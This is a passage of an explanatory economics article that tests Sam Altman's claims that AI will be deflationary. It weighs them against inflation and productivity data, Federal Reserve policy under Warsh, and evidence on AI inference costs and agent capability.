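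He made an exception for things that government or social policy keeps scarce. According to Serious Insights, his example was building houses in San Francisco. AI could draw up the plans for almost nothing, but the builder would still need land and a permit.

Falling prices probably wouldn't close economic gaps. If every dollar buys twice as much, a family with $1,000 in the bank gains far less than one with $1 million. A family in debt could lose, because it would owe the same number of dollars even if its wages fell along with prices. Altman's better argument was that cheap AI would let people who haven't been treated fairly start companies or do science. He thought this "should be an equalizing force in society," as long as governments didn't "screw up the policy around it in a big way," which he said could happen. He could also imagine AI concentrating power and wealth, and he wanted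 policymakers to make preventing that one of their main goals.

Altman gave no date for deflation, but he made two dated forecasts that people can check. He said that by the end of 2026, someone with a good idea could spend $100 to $1,000 on inference and produce software that would have taken a team a year. He also said that by the end of 2027, intelligence at the level of GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's newest main model when he spoke, would cost at least 100 times less.

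According to Stellar Moments, Altman added that many customers now wanted the same output 100 times faster, even at a higher price, and that OpenAI had put less work into speed.

Altman had been predicting for years that AI would lower prices. In 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero, which would lower the cost of goods and services, according to Neely's *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (2026). In March 2025 he told a private Morgan Stanley conference that people underestimated AI's deflationary effect, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Warns AI Will Be Deflationary*.

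### From cheaper goods to deflation

Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, so it costs $100,000 to make. If an engineer with agents can make it in 100 hours with $1,000 of inference, the cost drops to $11,000. Competition should then bring down the price, because a company that still charges $100,000 will lose its customers to one that charges $20,000. A company with no serious competitors can keep the savings as profit.

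This makes software cheaper, but deflation is a fall in the general level of prices. Televisions have become cheaper for decades while the cost of living has gone up. Let $w$ be the share of spending that goes to goods AI makes cheaper, $a$ the change in their prices and $b$ the change in all other prices. The overall change is

$$w \times a + (1 - w) \times b$$

If AI halves the price of goods that make up 2% of spending, and everything else rises by 3%, then

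$$0.02 \times (-50\%) + 0.98 \times 3\% \approx 1.9\%$$

so prices still rise. If those goods make up 10% of spending, prices fall by about 2.3%. The dividing line is just under 6%.

Even at 10%, the fall is hard to repeat. If people buy the same quantities, the goods that halved in price make up only about 5% of spending the next year. If their price halved again, overall prices would still rise by about 0.3%. For overall prices to keep falling, people would have to buy much more of what AI makes cheap, or AI would have to cut the cost of more kinds of goods.

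Robots matter to Altman's prediction because households spend much more on housing, food and transport than on anything made entirely at a computer. Office work is usually a small part of the cost of those things. If it makes up a fifth of a product's cost, halving the cost of the office work lowers the total by only 10%.

### Why prices could keep rising

Central banks try to prevent deflation, partly because it makes debts harder to repay. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed billions of dollars to build and lease data centers, would owe just as much if the price of computing collapsed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2% a year. If AI pushed inflation below that, the Fed would cut interest rates, and people and companies would borrow and spend more, which would push prices up again. AI could make Americans much richer while prices still rose by 2% a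 year.

The Fed can't cut rates far below zero, so a big enough shock could cause deflation that it couldn't stop. But it had plenty of room to cut in late October 2026, when its main rate was between 3.75% and 4%.

The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, is also optimistic about AI. Before he took the job in 2026, he argued that AI could become a powerful disinflationary force, according to *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026). Disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, so this was a milder prediction than Altman's.

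Some services will still need just as many hours of work, which is another obstacle to deflation. A nursery worker can look after only so many toddlers, however good AI gets. If pay rises in jobs where AI makes people more productive, the nursery has to pay more as well or its staff will leave. It isn't looking after any more children, so it raises its fees to cover the higher wages. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the example of musicians.

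But nursery workers can demand higher pay only if they have better jobs to go to. If AI replaced large numbers of office workers, many would apply to nurseries, and pay there could fall. Baumol's argument is therefore weakest if AI takes over most paid work.

AI companies also raise some prices by building data centers, which need electricity, equipment and construction workers that other people want too. In March 2026 Altman described shortages at a conference held by the investment company BlackRock. He mentioned turbines, voltage transformers and memory chip factories, and said that all of these bottlenecks require more skilled tradespeople (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

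*Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by October Warsh was linking the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) argues that AI is clearly adding to inflation now, and that Warsh's hope of lower inflation is a long-run bet. AI could raise inflation now and lower it later, because companies pay for data centers before they can sell anything made there. The lower inflation could take a long time to arrive, since OpenAI alone planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030.

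### Futurism's criticisms

Tangermann dismissed Altman's prediction two days after the town hall, saying that almost every economic system in history has been inflationary. That isn't a strong objection, because American prices fell for much of the late 19th century while the economy grew quickly. However, the country had no central bank then, whereas the Federal Reserve now aims for 2% inflation, so that period is a poor guide to what would happen today.

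Tangermann also wrote that AI was "incredibly far" from raising efficiency enough to offset inflation, and noted that the Fed had kept interest rates steady that day because inflation was high. This was a fair description of conditions in January, but Altman was predicting what would happen later.

The article's claim that AI was largely failing to raise productivity has held up less well. It cited research on the AI of the time and surveys in which fewer people said they used AI at work. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but heavy use of them doesn't prove higher output, so national productivity figures are a better test.

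Finally, Tangermann connected AI with layoffs that make it harder for people to get by. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can lower its prices, so layoffs are consistent with the prediction. But someone who has lost their salary won't benefit much from a 10% cut in the price of insurance. This is a good reason to doubt that deflation would help the people the questioner had in mind, though in October Warsh said unemployment was lower than a year earlier.

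### Inflation and productivity in late 2026

American consumer prices have kept rising since the town hall. In September 2026 they were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, and in October they rose another 0.4%, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). Cameron (2026) explains in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that October has no annual rate because a government shutdown interrupted data collection a year earlier. Over the five years ending in October 2026, prices rose 22% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026), or about 4% a year.

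The Fed raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) mentions the continuing war with Iran as a contributor to inflation, so AI investment is not the only cause. The Fed left rates unchanged in October, but Warsh said that "inflation is too high" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). After the October price figures came out, investors thought another rate increase in December was more likely.

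Electricity prices rose 0.9% in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). Altman had acknowledged in March that people blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, but one month's increase doesn't show to what extent data centers are responsible.

Productivity grew, but not nearly fast enough to bring down prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, near the bottom of its range over the past two years. The change in what companies pay workers for each unit of output is roughly

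$$\text{growth in hourly pay} - \text{growth in output per hour}$$

If pay rises 4% a year, for example, and productivity grows 2.1%, labor costs per unit of output still rise by about 1.9%. Productivity would have to grow almost twice as fast to keep those costs level. Warsh called productivity growth strong, and perhaps AI is responsible for some of it. But if AI were already replacing a large share of paid hours across the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up noticeably.

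### The 100-fold fall in the price of AI

AI itself is getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, around 725 times less.

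A 100-fold fall in two years is tenfold a year, the same rate Altman gave on a visit to Delhi in February 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India*. At Epoch AI's average rate, the price would fall

$$13 \times 13 = 169$$

times in two years. The fall could be larger for GPT-5.2, because the price of a new level of performance drops fastest at first. It falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, the total fall over two years is around 350-fold. Altman's 100-fold claim therefore looks likely to come true on tests like these, quite possibly well before the end of 2027.

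Other tasks may get cheaper more slowly. Epoch AI had earlier found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. One reader of the newer study pointed out that the cost of answering a test question leaves out much of the cost of real work, including failed attempts, checking and the person who approves the result. Those costs probably fall much more slowly, especially the last one.

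Another reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay for some of the price reduction. OpenAI does spend about twice as much as it takes in. But doubling its prices to cover its costs would be a small change compared with a 13-fold fall every year.

The prices companies pay have fallen less. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price of tokens for customers of Ramp, the payments company, fell 41% between March and September. A 13-fold annual decline would have cut it by about 72% in six months. Companies probably switch to a better model when one comes out, so they get more for their money instead of paying much less.

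Their total bills can therefore rise even as tokens get cheaper. In June, Altman called customers' token costs "a huge issue" (Morales, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*). The lower prices could also signal weaker demand. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, says they raise questions about an investment boom that relies on almost unlimited demand for computing.

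### Can $1,000 replace a team for a year?

The deadline for Altman's claim about software was less than four weeks away in early December. The best general evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

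A team of five people working 2,000 hours each would put in 10,000 hours in a year. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach that length in

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10{,}000}{27}\right) \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

or around the middle of 2029. This comparison is too strict, however. Nobody has to give an agent a whole year's work in one go. A person can divide the program into hundreds of small jobs, check each one and have the agent redo the failures. For a small team, or a team that spent half its year in meetings, the gap is also much narrower.

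Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to AI. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Altman partly allowed for this by asking the user to supply a good idea. But a team makes hundreds of smaller decisions a year, and many of them have no answer a computer can check.

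The price is the more doubtful part of the claim. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day in October, so $1,000 would last less than half a day. If $1,000 routinely bought a team's yearly output, that researcher would be getting more than two years of a team's work every day. Yet OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Research is less predictable than building an ordinary app, and a careful programmer could use a cheaper model, but there is an enormous difference between the output the claim implies and what the agents achieved.

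Altman promised only "a piece of software," so one good example would be enough. The niche product he described to Axios, which he said would once have cost millions of dollars in engineers, would count if its creator spent no more than $1,000 on inference. The claim is probably true of some self-contained programs with clear requirements, but it isn't true of software in general. The $1,000 also doesn't pay for the time of the person directing the agents.

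### The "forever deflationary world" and paid work

Altman has since extended the prediction to economic statistics. In a conversation with the investor Vinod Khosla at IIT Delhi, an Indian engineering university, he called gross domestic product (GDP) "a terrible metric because AI is so deflationary," according to Telecom Live's *GDP ill-suited for the age of AI, Sam Altman tells Vinod Khosla*. At the BlackRock event in March, he said he could see GDP going "down and down" while life improved. He also said, "I don't know what it means to live in a forever deflationary world." He was describing a possibility, though Fortune (2026) presented it as a prediction.

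The argument is weaker than it sounds, because economists normally adjust GDP for price changes. If a country produces 5% more and its prices fall by 8%, the dollar value of its output falls by about 3.4%, but its adjusted GDP rises by 5%. Altman's argument is stronger for things people no longer pay for. If a family stops paying an accountant $500 a year and asks a free chatbot instead, measured output may fall even though the family gets the same help.

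He also doubted that AI would soon be too cheap to charge for. According to Rev's transcript of the same talk, he said he hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter," then predicted that people would "buy it from us on a meter." He expected some customers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single problem, and eventually billions.

Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, connects deflation to the loss of paid work. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that $15 trillion of American GDP is labor and "will mostly go away," leaving a "hugely deflationary economy." But most people's spending comes from their wages. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, prices would fall because people couldn't afford to buy things, which would be a depression. The article compares his forecast with a hypothetical scenario for 2028 from Citrini, a research firm, in which unemployment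 reaches 10.2% and American shares lose 38% of their value. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that both men support ending income tax for most Americans. That would help people with jobs but wouldn't replace lost wages.

Altman's predictions about prices and hiring both assume that AI reduces the paid hours needed for a given amount of work. But prices could fall without hiring slowing, because cheaper software can attract enough new customers to keep engineers employed. Altman said at the town hall that he expected this to happen.

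Deflation across the whole economy is less likely when jobs are plentiful. If demand rose like that in most occupations, people would keep earning and spending, and the Fed could probably keep inflation near 2%. Lasting deflation is more likely if AI replaces paid hours faster than people find new work. Altman seemed to recognize this danger in March, when he said that in many current jobs it is hard to "outwork a GPU," the type of chip that runs AI models. He believed people would eventually find new things to do, but expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment."
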